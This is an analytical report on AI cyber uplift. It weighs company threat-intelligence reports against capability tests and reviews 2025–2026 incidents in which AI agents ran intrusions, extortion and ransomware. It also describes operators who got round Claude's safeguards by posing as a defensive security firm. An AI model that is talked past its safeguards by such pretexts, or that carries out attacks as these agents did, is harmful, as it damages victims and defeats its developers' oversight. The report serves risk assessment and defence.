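# Reports of Observed AI Misuse and Capability Trends as Evidence of Cyber Uplift

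## What is being disputed, and what counts as uplift?

Cyber uplift is how much more an attacker on computer systems achieves with artificial intelligence (AI) than the same attacker would with the best non-AI tools available. AI developers need to estimate uplift when deciding which models to release and with what safeguards, and governments need to estimate it when deciding how urgently to prepare. Nobody can observe uplift directly, so people infer it from two bodies of evidence, which gave very different impressions for about two years.

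The evidence comes from threat-intelligence reports and capability tests. In threat-intelligence reports, analysts publish what they have seen attackers do, based on company logs, investigations of break-ins and captured malware (software written to do harm). Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic publish such reports. In capability tests, researchers give hacking tasks to a model in a closed environment and record which ones it completes. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) does much of this testing. Both kinds of evidence mainly concern large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from text and can write prose and code, answer questions and operate software tools.

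The mismatch was plainest in February 2026. That month's edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers getting "productivity gains" in researching targets, deceiving people and developing malware. In the same month, AISI staff estimated that the length of cyber task a model could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, a figure they later published in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* OpenAI's investigators had given a similar account to Google's a few months earlier. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, Nimmo, Bumanglag and colleagues (2025) wrote that attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster".

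In their report on the second quarter of 2026, Google's analysts wrote that they had not yet seen a fully autonomous attack pipeline deployed against real targets, according to the technology news site SiliconANGLE. In November they reported one. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system that went from finding a flaw to breaking in with no person involved at any stage. This narrows the gap between observed misuse and capability trends, but a single operation cannot show how much more harm attackers do with AI than they would do without it.

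### Who relies on which evidence

Defenders use threat reports in their daily work. Joyce (2025), writing in *Cloud CISO Perspectives* as head of Google's threat intelligence arm, says the company disables the accounts it catches and uses what it learns to strengthen its Gemini model and the filters around it. Security teams elsewhere read the reports to learn what to look for. The reports are based partly on private material. The May 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on Gemini, the group's own research and the casework of Mandiant, Google's incident-response unit.

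Governments and developers use capability tests to plan ahead. AISI tracks the rate of progress to help governments prepare, and it works with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK agency that advises businesses on security. Developers' published safety frameworks mostly follow an "if-then" rule, under which they add safeguards if a model crosses a capability threshold. A company can therefore publish a fairly calm account of misuse and, in the same quarter, tighten its safeguards because of a test score, without contradicting itself. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) object that nobody in this arrangement measures risk itself, so nobody can tell how much the safeguards reduce it.

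### Uplift as a comparison

Uplift is a counterfactual quantity: it compares what happens with what would have happened otherwise. In symbols,

U = E[H | AI] − E[H | best alternative]

where H is the harm that a given set of attackers does in, say, a year, and E is the expected value, the average over possible outcomes weighted by their likelihood. The attackers and the defences they face are the same on both sides of the minus sign. Only the tools change.

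Murray and colleagues model expected harm using four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. In the simplest case, multiplying these gives the expected yearly loss in money. AI can increase any of the four factors.

Sources differ on the baseline for measuring uplift. The formal model in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) uses a world with no AI assistant deployed, and Murray and colleagues use attackers who have little or no AI. A developer's framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) sets a stricter test, "material uplift (beyond other publicly available research or tools)", though the assessors complained that the developer never quantified "material". The stricter test is better. If an attacker asks a chatbot to write a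 program that scans a network for open ports, the chatbot provides almost no uplift because free scanners already work well, but the uplift would look large compared with an attacker who had no tools.

The uplift from a single new model also depends on what other AI an attacker could use instead, such as last year's models or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer seeing how it is used. A new release may therefore add little even if AI as a whole adds a great deal. In this report, "uplift" on its own means the effect of AI as a whole.

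Uplift also differs from the change in total losses. Defenders use AI too, and in *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (January 2024), the NCSC expected this to offset some of the attackers' gain. If attackers became twice as effective and defenders kept pace, yearly losses could stay flat despite large uplift, so flat crime statistics are weak evidence against uplift.

### Four forms of uplift

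The simplest form of uplift is speed: an attacker finishes the same work sooner. This matters little if the saved time is wasted, but it matters a lot when attackers are racing defenders. Once a vendor publishes a fix for a flaw, attackers try to exploit the flaw before owners install the fix. The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* said in May 2025 that the time from disclosure to attack had already shrunk to days. But fast output doesn't help if it is bad. After vendors fixed two flaws in PHP, a programming language common on websites, in October 2026, hundreds of supposed attack programs appeared within days, and Otto reports that most did not work.

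AI can also add scale, meaning more attempts or more of them at once. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, point out that software working in parallel could turn operations once limited by human labour into campaigns against many targets. Better quality has much the same effect, since a message that fools twice as many of its readers does as much as sending twice as many messages.

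Another form of uplift is access, where AI enables people to mount attacks they previously lacked the skill for. Joyce describes an underground market in illicit AI tools that matured during 2025 and lowered the barrier for less sophisticated and poorly funded attackers. These people are among the "same attackers" on both sides of the equation above, but their expected harm without AI is near zero. An estimate that covers only people who were already criminals will miss them.

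The last form is novelty, meaning attacks that nobody could mount before. When company analysts write that models gave attackers no new capability, they are usually denying this form of uplift. It is a demanding standard because a new method often serves an old purpose. Joyce recounts that in 2025 Google's analysts caught Russian government-backed hackers using malware that queried a language model for its commands as it ran. The technique was new in live operations, but it served the familiar purpose of copying documents from a victim's machine.

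Murray and colleagues classify uplift by its result instead of its form. They distinguish efficacy uplift (a higher chance of success), volume uplift (more attacks) and target uplift (the ability to attack larger, more valuable and better defended victims).

### Why "only productivity" is not "no uplift"

Phishing means sending messages that trick people into handing over a password or letting malware in. Spear-phishing targets particular people. Suppose a criminal team sends 1,000 tailored messages a month and one in a hundred works, so it has 10 victims a month. The team then starts drafting with an LLM and sends 10,000 equally well-tailored messages a month, with the same success rate. It now has 100 victims a month, so the uplift is 90 victims a month.

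The team in this story now has ten times as many victims, although it could already write every one of those messages, only more slowly. An analyst who read its chat logs would find drafting and translation, and could truthfully report productivity gains and no novel capability.

The sum assumes that the success rate holds steady and that nothing else limits the team. If recipients grow wary and the rate halves, the team has 50 victims. If the team can exploit only 30 stolen accounts a month by hand, it gains nothing from stealing more. Lukošiūtė and Swanda suspect that real phishing has a bottleneck like this. They note that the FBI's complaint centre saw no notable rise in reported phishing from 2022 to 2023, although ChatGPT came out in November 2022. An industry group, the Anti-Phishing Working Group, counted a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed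 to the closure of a free service for registering web addresses. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the email was probably never the hard part, but they allow that criminals may have been slow to adopt the tools. The figures cover only the first year or so of public chatbots and only phishing that was reported or detected, so they cannot rule out a later or less visible effect.

OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a group that used ChatGPT to write phishing emails in Chinese, English and Japanese and to help with its code. The group had hallmarks of Chinese state intelligence work, and OpenAI's investigators judged that it was seeking "incremental efficiency in existing workflows". Its members also looked into automating mass phishing with another company's model, but OpenAI could not confirm whether they went ahead. The case study describes the help the group received but does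 not give the number of messages sent or victims gained before and after, which an outsider would need to tell whether the uplift was trivial or tenfold.

### The stages of an attack

An intrusion is a chain of steps. Murray and colleagues follow MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' techniques under fourteen tactics. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) divides attacks on systems into seven steps. Four stages are enough for most purposes.

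- Reconnaissance: the attacker researches a target to find a way in.
- Entry: the attacker gets in, either through a person or through the software. Going through a person means social engineering, the manipulation of people into actions or disclosures that help an attacker; phishing is the common case. Going through the software means finding a vulnerability (a flaw) and running an exploit, the code that takes advantage of it.
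- Movement through the network, or lateral movement: the attacker gets from the first machine to the ones that matter, often by collecting passwords on the way.
- Theft or damage: the attacker copies data out, which specialists call exfiltration, or disrupts the system. Ransomware gangs lock the victim's files and demand payment.

A zero-day is a flaw unknown to the vendor, or an attack that uses one before a fix exists. Once the vendor issues a fix, the zero-day becomes a known vulnerability, and attackers can use it only against systems whose owners have not updated them.

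Because the stages form a chain, help with one of them can matter less than it seems. Suppose each of the four stages has an even chance of success, given that the one before it worked. The whole attack then succeeds one time in sixteen. Perfect help with entry only doubles that, to one in eight. If a novice cannot move through a network at all, the chance of a complete attack stays at zero even with perfect help with entry.

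In January 2024, the NCSC's analysts forecast uplift over the next two years for each stage of a cyber attack. On their scale, "uplift" is higher than "moderate uplift" but lower than "significant uplift".

| Stage or task | Highly capable states | Capable states, firms selling to states, organised crime | Less-skilled hackers-for-hire, criminals and activists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Moderate uplift | Moderate uplift | Uplift |
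| Social engineering, phishing, passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant uplift, from a low base |
| Tools (malware and exploits) | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal uplift | Moderate uplift, from a low base |
| Lateral movement | Minimal uplift | Minimal uplift | No uplift |
| Exfiltration | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

These are expert judgements rather than measurements, and they predate the current generation of models. They still show why one overall figure for uplift can mislead. The analysts expected AI to give the most help to novices writing lures, and the least to anyone trying to move through a network they have already entered.

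### What has been seen and what is possible

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for scoring and comparing models. A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which a model has to carry out a multi-step attack. In both, the model usually works as an agent, pursuing a task over many steps by using tools and reacting to results. Testers often set a token budget, which limits how much text the model may read and write on one task, and therefore how much work it can do. Testers concentrate on frontier models, the most capable ones at a given date.

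The doubling figures are based on the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human expert time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. For example, AISI estimates that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, if the tasks are like those in AISI's own set and the model has 2.5 million tokens for each. The 16 minutes indicate the difficulty of the work, not how long the model takes. The doubling time is how long a measured capability, here the time horizon, takes to double.

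Threat reports describe what analysts have seen attackers do, while tests measure what a model can do on a set task. Uplift is the difference between what attackers achieve with AI and what they would achieve without it, and each kind of evidence usually lacks part of that comparison. Analysts seldom see the same attackers working without AI. Their reports are also open to selection effects, because some cases are more likely than others to be discovered or published. In 2026, Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, said that all threat actors could be assumed to use AI and that "their operations have benefited", but the remarks quoted in ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* do not include an estimate of how much.

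Testers can measure a model's capabilities, but their tests may include no attacker and often include no defender. AISI's staff acknowledge that their trend does not show how these capabilities would perform against defended, real-world systems, and they wrote that AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* "should not be read as a forecast".

Routine misuse and fast-rising test scores can both be real, for several possible reasons. Attackers may be slow to adopt existing AI capabilities, or may use them where no company is watching. The tests may leave out whatever makes real break-ins hard. Or the productivity gains may have been causing serious harm all along, as in the phishing example. If adoption is merely slow, test scores give advance notice of later attacks, but if the tests leave out the hard parts, scores could climb for years with little effect on victims.

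## What have company threat reports concluded since 2024?

OpenAI began publishing threat reports in February 2024, working with Microsoft. Microsoft already tracked more than 300 threat actors, 160 of them tied to governments. It passed what it knew about their online infrastructure to OpenAI, which looked for misuse of its own models.

In *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI*, Microsoft profiled five groups that had used OpenAI's models: one Russian, one North Korean, one Iranian and two Chinese. The Russian group, part of military intelligence, asked about satellite communications and radar imaging, possibly because of the war in Ukraine. The North Korean group looked up think tanks and experts that study North Korea, and drafted text probably meant for spear-phishing. The Iranian group had the model write phishing emails, including one that claimed to be from an international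 development agency. One of the Chinese groups used the model like a search engine. The model refused when that group asked for code that could have been used in an attack.

Microsoft's analysts concluded that attackers were treating AI as "another productivity tool". They had seen no particularly novel technique, and no significant attack that used the models they monitored closely. The findings covered only one developer's models and groups that Microsoft already knew, and the five groups it profiled were a sample.

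Google's analysts reached much the same view in *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (January 2025). Joyce later summarised the report as finding that attackers had until then used Gemini mostly for productivity gains. In later reports, the analysts restated the finding, saying that attackers had gained productivity rather than novel capabilities.

By October 2025, OpenAI's investigators had disrupted and reported on more than 40 networks that broke the company's rules, only some of them run by hackers. Three of the seven case-study chapters that Nimmo and colleagues published that month concern cyber operations, and the others cover scams, surveillance proposals and propaganda. In one of the cyber cases, a Russian-speaking developer with apparent links to criminal groups worked on password-stealing software. The model refused openly malicious requests, so the developer asked for harmless-looking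 pieces of code and probably assembled them elsewhere. In another, Korean-speaking users used the model to draft phishing emails about cryptocurrency and debug scripts.

OpenAI's investigators found no evidence that either group gained anything beyond what was already public. They also said they could not verify what the Russian-speaking developer did outside ChatGPT. Investigators can check whether a technique appears in public sources, but they can't check whether a particular user would have found it there or how long the search would have taken.

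### The first exceptions

In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group announced a "new operational phase" in which attackers no longer used AI only for productivity. As evidence, it cited malware that calls a language model while running.

The analysts listed five malware families with new AI features. They had seen three in real operations and classed the other two as experimental. Two of the three used a model to help find or collect a victim's files, and the third only contained text meant to get past AI-based security scanners. One of the experimental programs prompted Gemini to rewrite the program's code to avoid antivirus software, but in its current state it could not compromise a device.

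The headline somewhat overstated the report's findings. In the sections on how state-backed hackers and propagandists used Gemini, the analysts wrote four times that the activity resembled their January findings. The change was real but small, and most of the activity they saw still followed the old pattern.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's February 2026 report, which covers the last quarter of 2025, was more measured than the November announcement. The group wrote that no state-backed hacking group or propaganda operation had achieved "breakthrough capabilities" that fundamentally changed the threat. The two are compatible, because a new technique can have little effect on the overall threat. Google also said that language models had become essential tools for government-backed attackers, and that interest in agents was growing, but that it had no evidence yet of attackers using agents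 in real operations.

By the February report, Google's analysts could connect some prompts to later attacks. One unidentified group used Gemini to look for email addresses and account credentials, and soon afterwards targeted all of those accounts in a phishing campaign focused on Ukraine and the defence sector. A group based in China compiled information on individuals, some of them in Pakistan, and soon included similar targets in Pakistan in its campaign. These cases suggest that some routine research is preparation for attacks, but they do not show that either group would have failed to find its targets with an ordinary search engine.

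### Accelerator and weapon

Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft*, published in March 2026, distinguishes AI used as an accelerator from AI used as a weapon. It doesn't formally define either term, but its examples make the meaning fairly clear. AI is an accelerator when it drafts, translates, summarises or debugs while people choose the targets and decide when to act. It becomes more like a weapon when it carries out parts of the attack itself, as in malware that calls a model, or an agent that plans and adjusts without continual prompting.

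Microsoft mostly saw attackers use AI as an accelerator, even inside victims' networks. There, attackers used it to make sense of unfamiliar systems and suggest which machine to target next, but not to automate movement between machines. Microsoft's analysts had seen early experiments with agents but no large-scale use, and they attributed the lack of large-scale use to unreliability and operational risk. In the most advanced example, a North Korean group used agent tools to prepare its lures from start to finish, including creating fake company websites and testing malware.

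Microsoft's main case concerns North Korean IT workers who take remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities. They use AI to invent names, tailor CVs to job advertisements and put their own faces into stolen identity documents, and in interviews they disguise their accents with voice-changing software. Once hired, they use AI to answer colleagues' messages and technical questions, as many legitimate employees do. Microsoft says it has disrupted thousands of accounts linked to this activity. None of these tasks is new, but AI can provide access to jobs as well as speed. A worker who could not otherwise write fluently to colleagues might not have kept the job without it.

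A few weeks later came Microsoft's *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (2026), which made stronger claims. There was still typically a person in the loop, the company wrote, but AI was "upgrading" attacks as well as accelerating them. It backed this with a number, something that general assessments rarely contain. Click-through rates for phishing reached 54% when attackers built AI into the operation, compared with roughly 12% for more traditional campaigns. (Microsoft calls this a 450% increase. It is 4.5 times the rate, so an increase of 350%.)

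Taken at face value, Microsoft's figures show a large uplift in quality, with 540 of every 1,000 recipients clicking instead of 120. However, Microsoft does not say how many campaigns it compared or whether similar attackers ran the campaigns with and without AI. Groups that choose their targets carefully may get more clicks whether or not they use AI. The word "reach" suggests that 54% may be a peak rather than an average. A click is also only an early step towards stealing an account.

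The same article describes a subscription phishing service that sent tens of millions of emails a month and has been linked to nearly 100,000 compromised organisations since 2023. Microsoft attributes its reach to a division of labour, in which one criminal supplier provided templates, another provided infrastructure, and others distributed the emails or sold the access. Microsoft does not cite AI as a factor, and phishing was already possible on a large scale without it.

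### Ordinary requests on an industrial scale

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that attackers were moving to the "industrial-scale application" of generative models. The report described the first zero-day exploit that the analysts believed a criminal group had developed with AI. But the analysts wrote that attackers' most common use of language models, for research and troubleshooting, still "mirrors that of standard users". For example, attackers asked for charts of who works in the finance or security department of a large company, and one tried to identify the exact make and model of a particular person's computer.

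The table below lists typical tasks that Microsoft, OpenAI and Google reported between February 2024 and May 2026 for groups they linked or tentatively linked to four countries.

| Country | Research | Deception | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Satellite communications and radar | Suspected voice cloning of journalists for propaganda videos | Basic scripts; filler code to disguise malware |
| China | Intelligence agencies, prominent people, separatist organisations | Phishing emails in several languages; translation | Debugging; explanations of open-source tools; help with unfamiliar cloud systems |
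| Iran | Official email addresses; a target's possible business partners | Phishing emails; personas built around a target's biography | Research for custom malware; debugging |
| North Korea | Defence companies, their job roles and salaries; cryptocurrency | Fake recruiters and fake job applicants | Attempts at code to steal cryptocurrency; study of known flaws |

The table includes few criminals because analysts more often describe the tasks of groups they can tie to a government. Among the groups it does cover, the kinds of task changed little in two years, and nearly every task in the 2026 reports has a counterpart in Microsoft's five profiles from 2024.

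The volume seems to have changed more. Google's analysts described one Chinese group that consulted Gemini several days a week, for coding as well as research. In May they reported that a North Korean group had sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known vulnerabilities and check exploits for them. They judged that the resulting collection of exploits would be "impractical to manage without AI assistance". Few passages in these reports compare what attackers could do with and without AI, as evidence of uplift requires, and this comparison is an opinion rather than a measurement. The uplift may have been considerable even though the task was entirely routine.

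The May report also contains the first sign of a shift in Google's position on agents. In February, its analysts had no evidence of agents in real operations. In May, they described a suspected Chinese group that had used two agent tools against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity company, leaving much of the search for weaknesses to the software. In March, Microsoft had reported only experiments with agents. Google and Microsoft see different victims, so the difference between their reports does not necessarily mean that attackers changed their behavior between March and May.

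### Less and less human involvement

Google's next report came out on 8 September. According to CyberInsider, the analysts relied on Mandiant's investigations, activity the company's defences had detected and their own tracking of threat actors. Gizmodo quotes their main conclusion, that attackers had "moved beyond simple prompt-based LLM interactions" and were building AI into several stages of an attack.

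Riley (2026), in *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials*, reports that the main change since May was that little human involvement remained. In the leading example, a criminal used a set of agents to collect thousands of passwords and other credentials in under six hours. The analysts had still not seen a fully autonomous attack. A group with alleged links to China used Gemini to design a system for automating the early steps of a break-in but got no further than trying to build it, and Google disabled the accounts and other assets involved.

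The September report covers April to June, so its "not yet" was already ten weeks old when it appeared. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) describes a November FBI alert about an open-source agent tool designed for security testing. Attackers had used the tool since at least August, before the report appeared, against organisations in finance, government, healthcare and other sectors. Because of this lag, a reader who took the report's statement as a description of September would have been misled.

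Google announced its new findings on 16 November under the headline *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026). The announcement also promotes Google's AI security products, which is a reason to look at the findings before the headline.

Otto describes the central case in Google Threat Intelligence Group's full report, *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*, as an attack that AI ran from end to end, and says the company regards it as a critical inflection point. The analysts he quotes make the narrower claim that attackers had automated the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities "without a human in the loop for the first time", which covers finding a way in and breaking in. Investigators also found scripts on the same server for exploring a network and guessing passwords, but neither Otto nor Markovic says whether a person or the AI ran them.

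Mancini (2026) reports in The Hill that the analysts rated the threat overall at "Stage 5", where AI carries out several stages of an attack with at least one human operator involved. Unattended break-ins are therefore still the exception among advanced attacks. Even so, Google's account had shifted in nine months from growing interest in agents to agents that exploit real systems unattended.

Google's account of attackers' methods hardly changed. *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) quotes Google's John Hultquist as saying that attackers still mostly go after "known, unfixed issues", but with much greater speed and scale. The new tools also left traces that made them easier to catch, a weakness Google's analysts expect to shrink as the tools and models improve.

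The amount of harm done by the greater speed is unknown. Matthews notes that Google did not disclose how many organisations the unattended system had successfully attacked. Google did publish a count of exploited zero-days, which Otto reports as 22 in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. Some of this increase may reflect uplift, but the count includes every exploited zero-day that Google's analysts knew of, whether or not AI was involved. Better detection would also raise the count, and August is a single month.

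### Why the verdicts are hard to compare

The companies agree fairly well on what attackers do with AI. In 2024, Microsoft proposed nine AI-related techniques for inclusion in MITRE's public catalogues, and in October 2025 OpenAI's investigators were sorting their cases under much the same labels. But the companies use different tests to decide how much this activity matters.

In 2025, OpenAI asked whether the model had given attackers something they could not have obtained from public sources. Microsoft asked whether the person or the software was in control. Google's analysts have mostly asked whether a technique is new, and in 2026 they paid increasing attention to how much of the work people still do. The unattended system from November is plainly a weapon by Microsoft's test, but by OpenAI's it might count as nothing new, because attackers have long raced to exploit newly fixed flaws.

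None of these tests measures uplift, and because the companies use different tests, differences between their conclusions over time may reflect a change of test rather than a change in what attackers do. Comparisons between reports from the same company are the safest, so Google's series gives the best evidence of a real shift during 2026. The same team reported first that it had not seen agents used in operations, then that it had, and then that one system had broken in without human supervision.

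In 2026, Anthropic mapped the misuse it had seen on its Claude models onto MITRE ATT&CK and gave each actor a risk score from 0 to 100, called the AI Risk Enablement Score. The score combines the threat the actor poses, the model's contribution to the requested harm, and the observed or potential impact. Only the model's contribution resembles uplift. A skilled state group that received trivial help could in principle score as high as a novice who received a great deal, because the group's own record raises its score. A high score also does not mean that anyone was harmed, because potential impact counts too.

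## Which reported attacks went beyond routine use of AI?

Between August 2025 and November 2026, investigators reported seven cases that went well beyond drafting, research and debugging. In five, an AI agent carried out steps of the attack itself. In another, AI planned the attacks and wrote the tools for a person with limited skills. In the seventh, AI probably helped criminals find a zero-day. People played some part in all three of the attacks that investigators or journalists have described AI as running "end to end".

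### Data extortion with a coding agent (August 2025)

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes and runs software on a user's computer. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) reported that a criminal had used it to steal data from and extort at least 17 organisations within a month. The company calls the use of coding agents to operate on victims' networks "vibe hacking". The victims included healthcare organisations, emergency services, religious institutions and government bodies. The Japan Times (2025) reported ransom demands of $75,000 to $500,000 in cryptocurrency.

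An attacker used Claude to research targets, collect passwords, steal data and write a ransom note tailored to each victim. Claude also analysed stolen financial records to decide how much to demand, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic Details AI-Driven Extortion Spree as It Tightens Safeguards on Claude*. Anthropic's investigators could follow this work because it ran through their own model, but they could probably see less of what happened afterwards. The published sums are what the attacker demanded, not what victims paid.

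Jacob Klein, who heads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end". He added, in remarks quoted by the security news site OODA Loop, that a single "sophisticated actor" could now do what might once have taken a team. Anthropic also presented the case as a sign that agents lower the skill barrier for cybercrime, but Klein's comparison suggests instead that one skilled criminal can do the work of several.

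That is uplift in scale, though its size depends on what the other team members would have done. If four people working by hand could have attacked the same 17 organisations in the same month, AI saved the labour of three people. Total harm then rises only if those three run their own campaigns, or if people who could never have assembled a team start launching attacks. Nobody has published evidence on either point.

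### The espionage campaign (November 2025)

Anthropic's next major case, described in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), was an operation that the company attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, the group's operators got around Claude's safeguards by posing as a cybersecurity firm doing defensive tests, and Claude then carried out 80 to 90% of the operation independently. The group broke into a small number of its roughly 30 targets worldwide, which included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

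The 80 to 90% figure is a share of the work, not a direct measure of uplift, but it can give a rough upper limit on uplift. If people do only 10 to 20% of the labour that an operation would need by hand, and their time is the only constraint, the same staff can run five to ten times as many operations.

Both assumptions favour a high estimate of the AI's contribution. A spy agency is also limited by how many stolen documents its analysts can read and how many break-ins it can attempt before somebody notices. The percentage may count actions instead of hours, in which case a thousand quick scans would far outweigh one decision about whom to spy on. A state-backed group could probably have attacked many of these organisations without Claude.

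Critics objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. These are traces such as internet addresses, domain names and file fingerprints that other organisations can search for in their own systems. Anthropic also published no sample commands or log extracts. Specialist firms such as Mandiant usually publish pages of such details. Without them, outsiders could not check the percentage or the link to China, and defenders had little to look for.

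A few months later, Amazon's security team warned in AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) that indicators have limited value when attackers rely on ordinary open-source tools, because legitimate security testers use the same tools. This partly answers the criticism, but Amazon still published two addresses that its attacker had used, so Anthropic could perhaps have offered something similar. The cases from 2026 make Anthropic's account more plausible, since other companies have now recorded agents doing comparable work, but they cannot confirm the 80 to 90% figure.

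### More than 600 firewalls (February 2026)

The attacker in Amazon's case left working files on a publicly accessible server. Amazon's investigators found AI-written attack plans, the source code of the attacker's tools, configuration files from victims' systems, and the attacker's notes on what went wrong. The files gave them an unusually full view of one criminal operation.

Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking individual or small group gained access to more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. These devices control the traffic between an organisation's network and the internet. The attacker got in through management login pages that the owners had left open to the internet with weak passwords and no second login check, and did not exploit any flaw in the devices. According to Cybersecurity Dive, Amazon published its findings on 20 February, two days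 after the last recorded activity.

The attacker used at least two commercial AI services. One wrote tools and attack plans that included instructions for each step, expected success rates and time estimates. The attacker asked the other for advice when stuck inside a network. Once, the attacker submitted a complete map of a victim's internal network, including working passwords, and asked for a plan to reach more machines.

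In several organisations, the attacker reached the central system that manages user accounts and copied all of its credentials. The attacker also targeted backup servers. Ransomware gangs often do this so that victims cannot restore their files, but AWS does not report that any ransomware followed.

Amazon's analysts judged the attacker's own skill to be low to medium. When a plan did not fit the victim's network, the attacker could not fix a failing exploit or improvise, and moved on to an easier victim. The attacker's notes record repeated failures against systems whose owners had installed patches or closed off unnecessary connections. One assessment described a victim's key systems as "well-protected".

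The figure of 600 does not measure uplift. Criminals have long used automated tools to try common passwords on exposed login pages, so the attacker might have taken over many of the same firewalls without AI. The figure also counts devices, and in some clusters several devices seemed to belong to one organisation.

What the attacker did after entry is stronger evidence of uplift. In 2024, the NCSC forecast that AI would not help less-skilled attackers move through networks. If Amazon's assessment of this attacker's skill is right, that forecast was too low by early 2026, at least for poorly defended networks. The attacker still depended on well-known open-source tools, but AI supplied much of the knowledge needed to use them. This is uplift in access. There was also some uplift in scale, since Amazon wrote that the volume and variety of custom tools would normally point to a well-resourced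 development team.

### A zero-day that AI probably helped to find (May 2026)

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that several prominent criminal groups had been planning to attack a large number of systems at once. Its analysts found that one of the groups' exploits targeted a previously unknown flaw in a popular open-source tool for managing computers through a web browser. The exploit let an attacker skip the second login check, such as a code sent to a phone. Google told the vendor about the flaw and thinks it may have stopped the criminals before they used the exploit.

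Google's analysts inferred the use of AI from the script itself, without seeing anyone ask a model for help. The script was laid out like a textbook example, was full of teaching notes, and included an invented severity score for the flaw. From this they had "high confidence" that a model had helped both to find the flaw and to write the exploit. They did not believe the model was Gemini.

The invented score is good evidence that a model wrote at least part of the script. Tidy formatting is weaker evidence, since some programmers also write that way. Neither shows whether a person or a model found the flaw. A person could have found it by reading the code and then asked a chatbot to write a working program to exploit it.

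The analysts also cited the type of flaw as evidence that AI had found it. The developers had written an exception into the program that contradicted its security rule. Conventional scanning tools look for crashes and mishandled input, so they tend to miss such logical errors, while language models are increasingly good at spotting them. This makes AI discovery more likely, but people find logical errors too.

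Google's analysts wrote in May only that they believed criminals had used AI to build a working zero-day exploit, but in September Riley called this the "first confirmed case" of such use.

The exploit also required a valid username and password, which the criminals would have had to steal or guess first. At most, the case shows criminals getting help with work that normally requires a specialist. Human researchers regularly find zero-days, so the case does not show that the attack would have been impossible without AI.

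### Credential theft in under six hours (September 2026)

The evidence for the next case came from Mandiant's incident investigation rather than a model developer's logs. Mandiant traced the theft of thousands of credentials to a suspected financially motivated attacker. The attacker first broke into one organisation's cloud computing account and, from there, built a system of AI agents that scanned other organisations and collected their credentials.

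ITPro reports that the attacker planned, built and ran this campaign in less than six hours, using a coding chatbot, a simple prompt and a set of instructions for the agents. While the campaign ran, the agents fixed technical problems and switched between IP addresses without human help. The traffic looked legitimate because it came from the first victim's addresses.

The article's opening line also attributes the first break-in to agents, but its more detailed account matches Riley's, in which the attacker broke in and then set up the agents. The agents followed playbooks that the attacker had prepared, and the six hours may not include the time spent writing them.

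This is one of the clearest cases of AI speeding up an attack. Criminals could already collect passwords in bulk with ordinary scripts, but someone had to write the scripts and fix them when they failed. Here AI software did much of that work during the attack. ITPro describes the scale and speed as typical of larger, better-resourced groups. That comparison is useful, but it isn't a measurement, because nobody timed the same attacker without AI.

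Google's John Hultquist said that criminals like these would gravitate towards attacks "faster than we can respond to". Finishing in six hours rather than a week could have decided whether the theft succeeded if the first victim's security staff needed a day to notice the intrusion, but it would have mattered much less if they needed a month.

### JadePuffer and the lost key (July 2026)

Clark (2026), in *JADEPUFFER*, called the JadePuffer attack the first documented case of ransomware run by an AI agent. The agent destroyed the decryption key, which is what ransomware victims pay for. Clark is head of threat research at the cloud security firm Sysdig, which named the unknown operator JadePuffer.

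The agent entered through a known flaw in a program for building AI applications and searched the machine running it for passwords and access keys. It then attacked its real target, a separate database server. There it encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals along with entire databases, and left a ransom note. It displayed the encryption key once and never saved or sent it, so the victim could not have recovered those records even by paying. According to a comment in its code, the agent had already copied the data elsewhere, but Clark found no evidence of this.

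Sysdig's researchers captured more than 600 separate pieces of code that the agent ran. Clark refers to a file "inside the jail" and to text planted for the agent to read, so the first machine may well have been a decoy, which would explain how the researchers captured so much.

Clark lists four lines of evidence that a language model was in control:

- The code was full of plain-English comments explaining each action and why a database was worth destroying. People rarely annotate code that they intend to run once.
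- After a failed login, the agent took 31 seconds to work out the cause and run a correct fix with several parts.
- It acted on free text placed on the target in a way that required understanding the text. This happened in sessions weeks apart.
- The ransom note's bitcoin address is a standard example in developer documentation, so a model could have reproduced it from its training data.

The first three are persuasive together. The fourth is much weaker, as Clark largely concedes. The address is also a live account with 737 recorded transactions, so the operator may own it.

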